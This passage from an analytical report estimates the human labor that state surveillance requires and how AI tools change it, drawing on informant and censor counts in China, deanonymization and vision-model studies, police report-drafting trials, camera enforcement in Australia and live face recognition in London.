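The Chinese figure also excludes the Ministry of State Security, a separate agency that plays a smaller part in domestic surveillance, and ordinary officers at local police stations, who do most of the routine surveillance under the political branch's direction. These officers spend an unknown share of their time on surveillance, so counting all of them would overstate the labor involved and counting none of them understates it.

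China has far fewer political police per person than East Germany had, and informants make up much of the difference. Pei estimates that 0.7–1.1% of China's population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, serve as general informants, mostly without pay. The upper end is close to the share of East Germans who informed for the Stasi, about 1.2%. The estimate leaves out the specialized informants whom the police recruit themselves. The Stasi had two informants for each full-time employee, while China has roughly 100 to 260 for each political police officer, so universities, neighborhood committees and state-owned companies manage most of them.

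How much informants report is less clear. In 2005 the political police in one district of Daqing recruited nearly 800 informants. Yet Pei finds that the political police of an average city collect only several hundred pieces of relevant intelligence a year. Unless Daqing was exceptional, many informants must go a year without reporting anything the police consider useful. They may still deter people who suspect someone is listening.

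Following people closely takes far more labor. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target, the same number as in the FBI's method. Pei estimates that 7.3 to 12.7 million people are on the two main police and party blacklists. Assigning five watchers to each of them would take 37 to 64 million watchers.

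Official spending figures leave out most of this work. WBUR (2024) reports that China's domestic security spending rose twenty-four-fold between 1991 and 2020, but the figure covers the whole security budget and excludes unpaid informants. If cameras replaced some of those informants, recorded spending would rise by the full price of the cameras. The equipment also needs labor. Pei notes that face recognition cameras need constant cleaning and data networks need regular repair, and that local governments, which pay about 85% of domestic security costs, may struggle to afford this upkeep.

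Officials write yearbooks to report accomplishments, so they may exaggerate how many informants they recruited and omit how many dropped out. Pei says researchers know little about how the high-tech part of the system works because the details are secret. His evidence shows that China still used a great deal of human labor, but it cannot show how much more it would have needed without the technology.

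### Human censors

Collecting online speech takes almost no labor, because users send their posts to a company's servers. Nearly all the work is reading them. Chinese websites employ censors to satisfy the government, and the state employs others. Nobody publishes a complete count, so estimates differ widely and cover different jobs.

The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts produced most of the figures. Their *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013) gave estimates for several groups, and their *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014) added one for private firms. King also gave a combined figure to The World, an American radio program, in 2014. The largest number comes from The Beijing News, a Chinese newspaper, by way of CNN and Reason's *China Reportedly Employs Around 2 Million People To Police the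 Internet* (2013).

| Group | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Censors in private firms | 50,000–75,000 | King and colleagues, 2014 |
| Censors in firms and government together | 100,000–200,000 | King, in The World |
| Internet police | 20,000–50,000 | King and colleagues, 2013 |
| "50 cent party", who post comments for the government | 250,000–300,000 | King and colleagues, 2013 |
| "Public opinion analysts" | about 2 million | The Beijing News, in Reason |

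The figures in the table can't be added into a total, because the groups may overlap and the 50 cent party writes posts rather than reviewing them. The 2 million analysts work for the party's propaganda department, news websites and commercial companies. Some of those companies may only want to know what customers think of them, so the analysts can't all be called censors. The narrower figures also conflict. The 2013 estimate for government censors alone was about 200,000, which is the top of King's later range for government and firms together.

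The estimate for private firms has the clearest origin. The three researchers set up a social media site inside China that nobody else could use, renting server space and installing one of the country's most popular forum programs. They asked the companies' support staff how to keep out of trouble with the government. Answering such questions was part of the employees' job, so they did not face the risk that censors take when they talk to researchers in secret. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

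King and colleagues applied this ratio to the whole country. Their result implies about 1.25 billion user accounts, close to China's entire population. Many people had several accounts, and marketing firms created others automatically, so there were fewer active users than accounts. The ratio also came from advice to a new customer, and a large company might need fewer censors per user. But the estimate leaves out censors who worked for the state.

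The ratio is at least plausible as a workload. If one user in ten posts once a day and a censor needs ten seconds to read each post (both numbers are invented), 50,000 users produce about 14 hours of reading a day, or about two working days for one censor.

The researchers also learned that when a user submitted a post, the site either published it at once or held it for review. Software made that choice, usually by looking for words on a list compiled by hand. Censors read the held posts, usually within a day or two, and published or deleted them. They could also read posts that were already online and remove them, typically within 24 hours. The forum program let a site assign different censors to spam and to politics, and delete posts in batches by date, user or keyword.

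UC San Diego's project summary, *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*, describes how researchers submitted 1,200 posts from 200 accounts at 100 sites to see what censors removed. Two-thirds of the sites automatically held back some posts, but their keyword lists were poor at identifying what the government wanted to suppress. People had to correct the results by hand, so the filters determined which posts censors read first but did little to reduce how much they had to read.

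The censors let through even harsh attacks on leaders and policies, but removed posts about events that might bring people onto the streets, including posts that took the government's side. King and colleagues believe the leadership finds criticism useful because it reveals which local officials are making people angry.

Deleting posts about protests while leaving criticism up also saved labor. A sudden burst of posts about a protest is easy to spot, and once a censor has judged the protest dangerous, they can delete every post in the burst. Removing all criticism would have meant reading and judging posts one at a time. If the government tolerated criticism only for the information it contains, automated reading gives it no reason to stop. But if the labor of reading was part of the reason, a program that reads posts with almost no labor removes that part.

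## Experiments that compare models with human watchers and readers

A censor can delete a post without knowing who wrote it, but a state that wants to punish the writer has to identify them. Researchers have tested language models on identifying authors, and have tested models on recognizing faces, interpreting images and drafting police reports. Few of these studies timed a person and a model on the same material, so the human side of the comparison often has to be estimated.

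### Identifying the person behind an account

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, had an agent try to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The agent was a language model that could search the web and choose its own next step. The researchers already knew who the users were because each had linked to their LinkedIn page in their public biography. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. The agent read the summary and either named someone or gave no answer.

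It named 226 people correctly, which was 67% of the users (its recall). It named 25 wrongly, so 90% of the names it gave were right (its precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that the agent does in minutes what could take an investigator hours, but they did not time people on the same profiles. If an investigator needed three hours a profile, at the $50 an hour that an FBI agent costs, the 338 profiles would cost $50,700, or $224 for each of the 226 correct names. The agent would cost at most $1,352, or $6 per correct name. But someone would have to find the 25 wrong names among the 251 it gave. At half an hour a name and the same hourly rate, checking would add $6,275 and raise the cost to $34 per correct name. The investigator would still cost nearly seven times as much, though review would account for four-fifths of the agent's total. A state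 that skipped the checks would avoid most of this cost but pursue 25 people who had not written the posts.

Real targets would be harder to identify. People who link a forum account to their career page do not mind being recognized, so they freely mention employers, cities and projects. Most of those details remain after their names are removed, whereas someone hiding from the police would not have posted them. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to ordinary accounts better than the rate of right ones. In the test, the agent guessed wrongly for 7% of users. If it did the same with ordinary accounts but correctly identified only 10% of them, more than two in five of the names it gave would be wrong.

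The agent did worse on two smaller sets of Reddit users, identifying 25–52% of them at a precision of 72–90%. The researchers also tried it on scientists whose interviews the AI company Anthropic had published after redacting some details. Of 33 scientists, the agent named nine correctly and two wrongly, as far as the researchers could judge by hand. For the other 22, it refused or gave no name.

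A police force would usually have to search a much larger population. In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues used models to look for the Hacker News accounts of known LinkedIn users in a fixed pool. At 90% precision, the models found 68% of the accounts in a pool of 1,000 and 55% in a pool of 89,000. The researchers extrapolate that the models would find 27% in a pool of 100 million. Everyone they looked for had an account in the pool, which the police could not assume. How much a person writes also matters. When the researchers tried to link users across Reddit's film forums, they found 3% of those who had discussed only one film in both places and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

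*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed that the language models of the time could infer personal attributes from what people wrote, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. For instance, a complaint about a particular tram line reveals the user's city. Removing identifying details from the text did not prevent these inferences. But a city and an age group fit thousands of people, and an investigator still had to narrow them down to one. The newer models that Lermen and colleagues used can do the narrowing as well. Both teams think that the models rely on clues a skilled investigator would also notice, and that the models have lowered the cost of noticing them.

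### Matching faces

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on photographs that the developers never see. In one kind of test, the software searches a large database for another picture of the same person. NIST (2018) reported that 5% of such searches failed in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. It attributed the improvement after 2014 to convolutional neural networks, programs that learn visual patterns from examples. NIST also found that by 2018, at least 28 developers had software more accurate than the best from late 2013.

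Progress since then has been smaller in absolute terms. *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, a February 2023 article in the trade publication Biometric Update, reported that Idemia's software matched 99.88% of faces in a test with 12 million mugshots. Mugshots are easier to match than the photos many police have. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had cut its errors by more than 40% in a year on NIST's test of visa photos against border photos. The tests differ, so the two results are not directly comparable.

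Not every state buys the best software, either. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* (2026) covers a simpler NIST test, in which the software only decides whether two photos show the same person. A product that ranked 112th among more than 350 missed 1.08% of matching pairs when its threshold allowed one false match per million comparisons. At that threshold, a search that compares a photo with 12 million faces would turn up about 12 wrong people.

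No person can search a large photo collection as fast as software. At five seconds a picture, looking through 12 million photographs would take one person 16,700 hours, or about eight working years. People instead check what the software finds. Slides by Grother, a computer scientist at NIST, distinguish "lights out" identification, in which the system's answer stands, from an investigation, in which a person reviews a list of candidates. In his example, an examiner could review the eight highest-scoring faces, or only those scoring above a threshold, which leaves one face to check.

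As software improves, it can handle more searches "lights out", meaning without a person. But NIST found in 2019 that for at least 5% of images the scores were too weak for this. If a police force runs a million searches a year and an examiner spends two minutes on each result, checking all of them takes about 33,000 hours, the work of about 17 people. Checking only the weakest 5% takes about 1,700 hours, less than a year's work for one person.

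The photographs in these tests were mostly taken for identification, with the person facing the camera. The software does worse on the street. In the British test described earlier, a live system missed 11% of the listed volunteers at a threshold of 55.

### Understanding what a camera shows

Vision-language models can find a person holding a banner or standing on the wrong side of a barrier, which face recognition cannot do. In late 2026, researchers published several tests of these models' vision. Most tests asked single questions about still images. The answers are easier to grade than reviews of hours of footage, but the task is less like a guard's job.

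*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants, and 316 of them include an image. Kelly and colleagues asked each model every question six times. They kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, and dropped any group whose original question fewer than three out of four people could solve.

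This selection favors people, but the top five models still scored higher, answering 96–98% of all the questions correctly on a single try. The human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, typically in about a minute per question.

A camera system has to be right repeatedly, so Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times in a row. The top five models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest scored 18.6%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in the image, or miscounted objects. Some of these errors involved partly hidden objects, which are common in a crowd.

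| Model | Single try, all questions | All 16 tries right, all questions | All 16 tries right, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

The small, cheap models in the bottom row fell furthest behind on images, yet they are the ones that will tempt a state that wants to watch thousands of cameras around the clock. Paying for more computation also helped little with images. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency rose by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 on vision questions.

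Checking one model's answers with a second model is not much of a safeguard either, because models tend to fail on the same tasks. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant while mostly solving the other three. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analyzes 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models. Where five or more models failed a task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. Just over half of the failures were errors of perception. The two most common mistakes were missing the decisive visual clue and misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role, at about a fifth each. A system that confuses roles might report a steward as a demonstrator, and a second model would often make the same mistake.

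Models sometimes misread details that a suspicious official might look for, such as where a person is looking. An example in *HumanSightBench* (2026) shows a person whose head faces the viewer while the eyes look to the left. GPT-6 Astra and three Chinese models each answered all three times that the person was looking at the viewer. This single picture was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it does not show how common the mistake is.

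In *FlowBench* (2026), by contrast, GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category of real-scene questions about where objects are in relation to one another, even at low reasoning effort. It scored 94.2% on questions such as which of two objects is closer, compared with 87.2% for people, and 85.6% on questions such as how many objects lie within a certain distance, compared with 71.3% for people. People did better than the standard models on simulated scenes. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, but it suggests that a model can judge distances more accurately than a human guard.

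With footage, unlike single pictures, the watcher has to notice when something happens, and in most of it almost nothing does. *Artificial intelligence in police research* comes closer to this kind of work. It compares an AI program's measures of police body-camera video with those of trained human observers, who had already coded the video for an experiment on de-escalation training. All five of the program's measures correlated to some degree with the observers' records. That makes the program promising for research on thousands of encounters. It is weaker support for using the program to judge one officer or one suspect, since a program could report twice as many violations as the observers and still correlate with them perfectly.

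### Drafting police reports

Officers have to write a report after they stop or arrest someone, so better detection adds to their paperwork. Axon sells a tool called Draft One that uses a language model to draft these reports from body-camera audio. Its publicity quoted an officer who said that colleagues testing the tool spent 82% less time on reports.

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim with the police of Manchester, New Hampshire. The experiment randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, and recorded how long each of 755 reports took from opening the form to submitting it. Before the trial, a report took 55 minutes on average.

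The software made no significant difference to the time reports took. In the researchers' main model, reports by officers using it took 30 minutes less, but the margin of error was more than twice that because a few reports had stayed open for very long periods. A more informative analysis used a logarithmic scale, which gives those reports less weight, and found a difference of about 2%, with a plausible range from 20% less time to 20% more. That range allows for a modest saving but not for one of 82%. A comparison of 6,084 reports over a whole year also found no significant saving.

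Adams and colleagues suggest why. Officers already used templates for common offenses, so they could write the narrative faster than the vendor assumed. Much of the remaining work was data entry, such as creating a separate record for every witness and every item of property, which Draft One did not do. Its language model, GPT-4, is long out of date. A newer model would write a better draft, but it would also have to fill in the forms to remove most of the work.

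Hertfordshire police in England piloted a tool that drafted witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the tool produced a draft in two or three minutes but added an expected 18.5 minutes of work per incident. Officers had to check for invented details. One draft described a woman's height and hair color, which nobody had mentioned, and another reported clear weather. Officers who found writing difficult, including dyslexic officers, reported saving the most time, while experienced writers spent longer on corrections. The evaluation covered the tool's first version and, unlike the American trial, did not assign officers at random.

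Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months. According to the EFF, a digital rights organization, the deputy chief said that the time officers spent reviewing drafts had cut into the time they saved by not writing them.

Officers' own impressions are a poor guide to how much time the tool saves. On RTI International's criminal justice podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Adams said that about half of the Manchester officers who used it believed it had saved them time, and that other agencies had since found no saving either. This is a reason to doubt the departments that told KQED, a Californian broadcaster, that a report takes eight minutes instead of 23. KQED also reported that East Palo Alto pays about $70 a month per body camera for Draft One. Police staff time in Spokane, Washington, costs $0.76 a minute including benefits, according to the R Street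 Institute's *Unlocking the full potential of body cameras with artificial intelligence*. At that rate, each officer would have to save about 92 minutes a month to cover the cost of the software.

The drafts may also be less accurate. In a later experiment, Adams and his colleagues had 92 senior officers rate 80 of the Manchester reports without knowing which ones involved AI. The overall scores did not differ, but the reviewers rated the AI reports lower on accuracy. The ACLU quotes Adams as saying that the effect would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. The evidence is weak because the researchers tested six qualities, and a result this strong on at least one of them could easily arise by chance. Their finding about supervision is firmer, and it matters because requiring a human to sign off on a model's work does little good if the human cannot see where the model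 went wrong. Reviewers did no better than chance at telling which reports used AI, and approved both kinds equally often.

### The price of watching one camera for an hour

Drafting tools save little because a person still goes through every report. Watching is different, since a model can discard most of what it sees without troubling anyone. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), estimated what it would cost to have a model watch every surveillance camera in the United States. His assumptions also give a price for a single camera:

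- The model looks at one frame every ten seconds, or 360 an hour.
- Each frame takes up 1,000 tokens, the units in which developers charge for what a model reads and writes.
- Reading a million tokens costs $0.10, the price of a small, cheap model.

An hour of watching therefore uses 360,000 tokens and costs 3.6 cents. For the human side, assume that a guard costs $20 an hour and watches either one screen or 16. Assume also that a leading model costs $5 per million tokens. (The guard's pay, the number of screens and the leading model's price are all invented round numbers.)

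| Watcher | Cost per camera-hour |
|---|---|
| Guard with one screen | $20 |
| Guard with 16 screens | $1.25 |
| Cheap model, one frame every ten seconds | $0.036 |
| Cheap model, one frame a second | $0.36 |
| Leading model, one frame every ten seconds | $1.80 |
| Leading model, one frame a second | $18 |

A guard watching 16 screens costs about 35 times as much as the cheap model. The leading model, which made far fewer perceptual errors in the tests above, costs more than the guard even when it processes only one frame every ten seconds. The guard misses a lot, but so does a model at that frame rate, because someone who crosses the picture in four seconds has only a 40% chance of appearing in a frame.

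These prices cover only input tokens. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, wrote about 3,100 tokens of reasoning per question. If it wrote as much for every frame, and output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, an hour of watching would cost 48 cents. An operator could switch off most of the reasoning. For vision this may reduce accuracy only slightly, though the smallest models did much worse with no reasoning at all.

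Patel assumes 100 million cameras running all year, or 876 billion camera-hours. At 3.6 cents an hour, having a model watch them would cost about $31.5 billion, which he rounds to $30 billion. Guards watching 16 screens each would cost $1.1 trillion. The model would cost $315 billion if it processed a frame every second, and over $420 billion if it used full reasoning on every frame at the original, slower rate. Patel's total leaves out the cost of sending the footage from millions of shops, homes and offices to the model.

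The largest omission is the labor of reviewing alerts. A camera that sends one frame every ten seconds sends 8,640 a day. If the model raises a false alert on one frame in a thousand and a person needs thirty seconds to dismiss it, each camera requires 4.3 minutes of review a day. That labor costs $1.44 at the guard's wage, while the model costs 86 cents. A city with 10,000 cameras would pay $3.2 million a year for the model and $5.3 million for people to check its alerts. Checking alerts for the whole country would take 900,000 people working full shifts every day and cost about $53 billion a year.

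Patel expects the price of a given level of AI capability to keep falling tenfold a year, which would cut his $30 billion to $3 billion and then to $300 million. The wages of the people who check alerts will not fall like that, so with the same rate of false alerts, the national total would drop from $84 billion to about $53 billion in two years and then barely change. The cost of checking would also fall to $3 billion only if the model raised no more than one false alert in about 17,500 frames.

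## Operating figures from cameras that recognize people, vehicles and conduct

Australian road authorities and London's police have published enough figures to show how much of the work their vision systems do and how much people still do. Governments that use cameras against protesters or unveiled women publish far less, and the evidence about their systems comes mostly from courts, UN investigators and police tenders.

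### Phone and seatbelt cameras in Australia

When New South Wales began enforcement after its 2019 pilot of phone-detecting cameras, it planned to check 135 million vehicles a year, according to TechRadar's *NSW’s smartphone-detecting traffic cams go live this weekend*. The cameras checked 140 million in the 12 months from July 2024, according to the NSW Government's *Buckle up* (2025). At five seconds a vehicle, reviewing that many pictures by eye would take about 194,000 hours, or full-time work for about 93 people. A rich state could have hired them. Much of the change therefore comes from the camera itself, which replaced the officer at the roadside.

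New South Wales issued about 130,000 camera fines for phone use in the 2024–25 financial year, according to Collis (2026), in *AI road cameras rake in $100m as drivers fight fines*. Police had issued 37,500 in 2018. In July 2024 the state began using the same cameras to enforce its seatbelt law, which costs little once the cameras are in place. The NSW Government's *Seatbelt cameras reveal alarming rate of offences* reports that within three weeks the cameras had detected more seatbelt offenses than police had fined in all of 2023, and that more than 11,400 penalties had resulted.

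New South Wales has published little about its human reviewers, but auditors in neighboring Queensland and Victoria have traced pictures from the camera to the fine. The figures below come from the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) and the Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) report *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026).

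| Stage | Queensland, 2024 | Victoria, July 2023 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks | 208.4 million assessments | 31.4 million vehicles |
| Contractor's staff review | 2.7 million | about 4.6 million |
| State officials review | 137,000 | about 220,000 |
| Fines | 114,000 | 188,493 |
| Contractor reviews per fine | 24 | 25 |

Queensland counts one photograph more than once if the software checks it for several offenses, so the two top rows measure different things. The lower rows are easier to compare. In both states, the contractor's staff rejected about 95% of the cases the software flagged. State officials then rejected about one in six of the remaining cases in Queensland and one in seven in Victoria.

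The labor saved depends on how quickly people can dismiss a bad alert. At the invented times used earlier, five seconds to look at any vehicle's picture and thirty seconds to check an alert, Queensland's software would cut the first round of review from 289,000 hours to 22,500, or by 92%. Victoria's would cut it from about 43,700 hours to 38,500, or by only 12%, because it sends reviewers 147 of every 1,000 vehicles. If Victoria's reviewers can dismiss most alerts in five seconds, the saving rises to 85%. Some cases take longer because two of the contractor's employees in Victoria must independently agree on each likely offense, and a team leader settles disagreements.

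A 2026 proposal from the New South Wales transport department would remove human review and have software handle everything from the picture to the penalty notice, according to the Australian motoring site WhichCar. The proposal had yet to go before the government. Parliamentary data that Collis cites show reviewers rejecting about 15% of flagged seatbelt cases, 13,224 out of 85,328. Those figures cannot cover the whole of 2024–25, because she also reports more than 126,000 seatbelt fines for that year. If the software had flagged the same cases without review, the state would have sent those 13,224 notices too. It could raise the threshold for flagging to avoid them, but then more offenders would go unpunished. Critics compare the plan to Robodebt, an automated federal scheme for recovering welfare payments that a court found unlawful. Western Australia withdrew more than 2,000 of about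 53,000 fines from a similar system.

Phone use at the wheel has fallen by most measures. In 2025 the New South Wales cameras caught one driver in every 1,200 vehicles, down from as many as one in 400 at first, according to the Narrandera Argus' *Traffic infringements now under greater watch*. That is a drop of two-thirds. In *World First Bidirectional Enforcement in New South Wales* (2026), the camera supplier Acusensus claims a 93% drop. This fits a comparison with the 2019 pilot, which found phones in 1.2% of vehicles, but the pilot counted detections while the later figure counts fines, and the cameras may have been on different roads. Monthly phone fines have also fallen, to less than a third of the 19,718 recorded in March 2023, according to the NRMA. Becker's model predicts that cases rise and then fall when detection improves.

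Victoria's results are weaker. The share of road users breaking the phone and seatbelt laws fell from 0.69% in mid-2023 to 0.47% two years later. The business case had forecast that it would halve every year, which would have brought it to about 0.17%. In surveys, the share of drivers and passengers who reported using a phone was 52% in both 2022 and 2024. An independent evaluator found that the cameras caught many offenders but did less to change their behavior than a fine from a police officer or a day in court.

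VAGO could not tell whether the program had made the roads safer. Road deaths rose from 266 to 295 between 2022–23 and 2024–25, but the rise may have had nothing to do with phones, and the state had not counted phone-related crashes before the program started. Operating records reliably show how many vehicles a system checked, how many pictures people reviewed and how many fines followed, but not how many drivers would have put their phones away without the system.

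### Live face recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police publishes a row of figures for every deployment of live face recognition. The rows for January to August in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) add up to the following:

| January to August 2026 | Total |
|---|---|
| Deployments | 240 |
| Hours with cameras running | about 1,230 |
| Faces seen (police estimate) | about 4 million |
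| Alerts | 2,372 |
| Alerts confirmed as false | 13 |
| Arrests | 1,230 |
| Other outcomes | 263 |
| No action | 862 |

Police made about one arrest per hour of camera operation and about one per 3,250 faces scanned. Over a third of the alerts led to no action, though nearly all of them had picked out the right person. Police may take no action on a correct alert when, for instance, someone on the list is under court conditions and is keeping to them. Of the first 1,400 or so people arrested, more than 1,000 were charged or cautioned, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

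The log leaves out how many officers each deployment took. The Metropolitan Police refused a freedom of information request for these figures, saying that releasing them would harm its operations. As an invented example, each arrest took about ten officer-hours if ten officers attended, and about thirty if thirty did. Jessup, in *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, reports the force's view that the system is cheap, but outsiders cannot check this without the staffing figures. Officers also have to prepare. Before a deployment that Jessup attended for the BBC, they had compiled a watchlist of 16,000 people at about five in the morning, to be deleted at the end of the day.

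The force has tried to reduce the labor needed for observation. From October 2025 to March 2026 it mounted cameras on lampposts in Croydon, in south London, and monitored them remotely instead of from a van. It still needed officers to stop and arrest suspects, and it switched the cameras on only when officers were there to respond, according to the IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*. The pilot covered over 470,000 passers-by and led to 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* gives the rate as one arrest every 35 minutes. Croydon has a busy shopping street, so the higher rate may be due more to the location than to mounting the cameras on lampposts.

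The police point to their low error rate, but that rate depends on whether errors are counted per alert or per face scanned. According to deployment records cited by South West Londoner, 87.5% of alerts were false in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025. The share was about 0.55% in 2026. Per face scanned, 13 errors in 4 million is one in about 308,000. If London's cameras scanned 5 million faces a day (a hypothetical figure), the same rate would produce about 16 false alerts a day, or nearly 6,000 a year.

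The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many wanted people walk past. The London cameras produced about 590 correct alerts and three false ones per million faces. If police used the same software and list on streets where wanted people were a hundred times rarer, they would get about six correct alerts and still three false ones per million faces, so about a third of the people flagged would be misidentified. Officers used to a system that was right 99 times in 100 would have little reason to expect so many errors.

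A false alert can lead police to detain the wrong person. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, showed several identity documents after the cameras misidentified him. Officers still held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, South West Londoner reports.

Eight of the ten false alerts between September 2024 and September 2025 involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Its claim about significance is doubtful if the test is whether false alerts fall on Black people more often than their share of passers-by would predict. Even if 40% of passers-by were Black, about three times the Black share of London's population, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance only about one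 time in 80. The software may not be the only cause, since the makeup of the watchlist also matters.

Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objects to the scanning itself and calls the system a tool of mass surveillance, so a lower error rate would not meet its objection. Because a missed face leaves no record, the log also omits everyone on the list whom the cameras failed to recognize.

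Arrest figures don't show whether the cameras have made London safer, because officers might have found many of the same people at home or during an ordinary stop. The police say that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, but without a comparison to a similar area that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. Garbett (2026) argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, a report for the London Assembly, that the force has not published the figures needed to prove that the cameras improve public safety more than policing without them.

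The Metropolitan Police is expanding its use of facial recognition. It has made more than 2,100 arrests in total with live facial recognition and defeated a court challenge to its use of the technology, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. Permanent cameras are due on Oxford Street in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). In November the force announced that 100 officers were trying out handheld face recognition on the street, according to Big Brother Watch (2026).

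### Dress rules in Iran

Iran enforces its dress rules for women in cars much as New South Wales enforces its phone ban, by recording the license plate and holding the registered owner responsible. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in March 2025 that police and approved members of the public use an app called Nazer to report women with their hair uncovered, entering the plate, place and time. The owner then receives a text message warning that police will impound the car if it happens again. In 2024 the authorities extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport. The mission also reported that the authorities had flown drones over Tehran and the south of the country to look for unveiled women, and had installed face recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university.

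Volunteers observe and interpret conduct, and a vehicle register links each car to its owner. A vision model could replace the volunteers, but the system doesn't depend on one. Deciding and sanctioning take little work because a text message needs no hearing. In June 2023, two months after announcing that they would use cameras against unveiled women, the police said they had sent nearly a million warnings. They also said they had ordered owners to take about 133,000 cars off the road temporarily and had confiscated 2,000. Nobody outside the police has confirmed these numbers, and the police had reason to exaggerate, since the warnings work by frightening people.

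The government shelved a harsher dress law in December 2024 but kept the older rule that the app enforces. Even so, news agencies reported in late 2025 that many women in Tehran were going out uncovered. Violations had become easy to find, but punishing all of them would have required impounding a large share of the city's cars.

### Protesters in Moscow and Budapest

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an imprisoned protester. Police monitoring the messaging service Telegram found photographs of him, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 rubles for failing to give notice of a solo demonstration.

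In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Glukhin could not prove that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The court inferred that they had used it from how quickly they identified him and from the government's failure to deny it. Outside researchers counting such cases would face the same lack of records, so the 141 detentions over protests mentioned earlier may be an undercount.

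The ruling changed nothing in Moscow, because Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022 and a Russian law passed in June 2022 forbids carrying out the court's later judgments.

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned events that break the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors, which in effect banned the annual Pride march in Budapest. It also let police use face recognition to identify people who attended, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about $550). Police send still images to a forensic institute, which compares them with photographs the state already holds. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned most live face recognition by police in public places, but lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers a system that analyzes pictures afterward.

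More than 100,000 people marched that June in defiance of the police ban. In July the police announced that they would not fine the marchers. Fining them all would have taken about as much paperwork, before any appeals, as fining every driver caught in the New South Wales pilot. Face recognition would have made the marchers easier to identify, but the state would still have had to punish so many people under international press coverage. Charging an organizer takes far less work, and prosecutors later charged the city's mayor over the march.

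### The refit of China's cameras

China has had cameras with face and plate recognition since the mid-2010s. Pei told the Financial Times that the old system is reactive and poor at guessing the intentions of people not already on a watchlist. In 2024, after a series of violent attacks, the public security minister ordered improvements. Police and local authorities are now adding newer AI models to the old network, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*. The article summarizes the Financial Times's reading of more than a dozen procurement documents.

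The upgrade is meant to reduce the work of reviewing footage in two ways. Newer cameras from the Chinese manufacturers Hikvision and Huawei automatically raise alerts when a crowd forms, someone enters a closed area or a person on a bridge appears suicidal. Officers can also search recorded footage by typing a description, such as a woman in a red hat. A Hikvision manager said that police no longer need to go through footage by hand. Officially, the company claimed only that its products digitize routine tasks that used to rely heavily on manual review. Neither the manager nor the company gave the hours saved, the number of alerts that officers have to check or the share of relevant clips that a search misses.

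The tenders are for modest, targeted purchases. Yaodu, in Sichuan province, asked for about 175 cameras with video analysis. Police in Datong asked for cameras that identify sex, posture and clothing. Some agencies keep their old cameras and replace only the computers that process the video, which saves the cost of sending video to the cloud. A tender shows that an agency wanted a function, but not whether the function works or whether officers use it.

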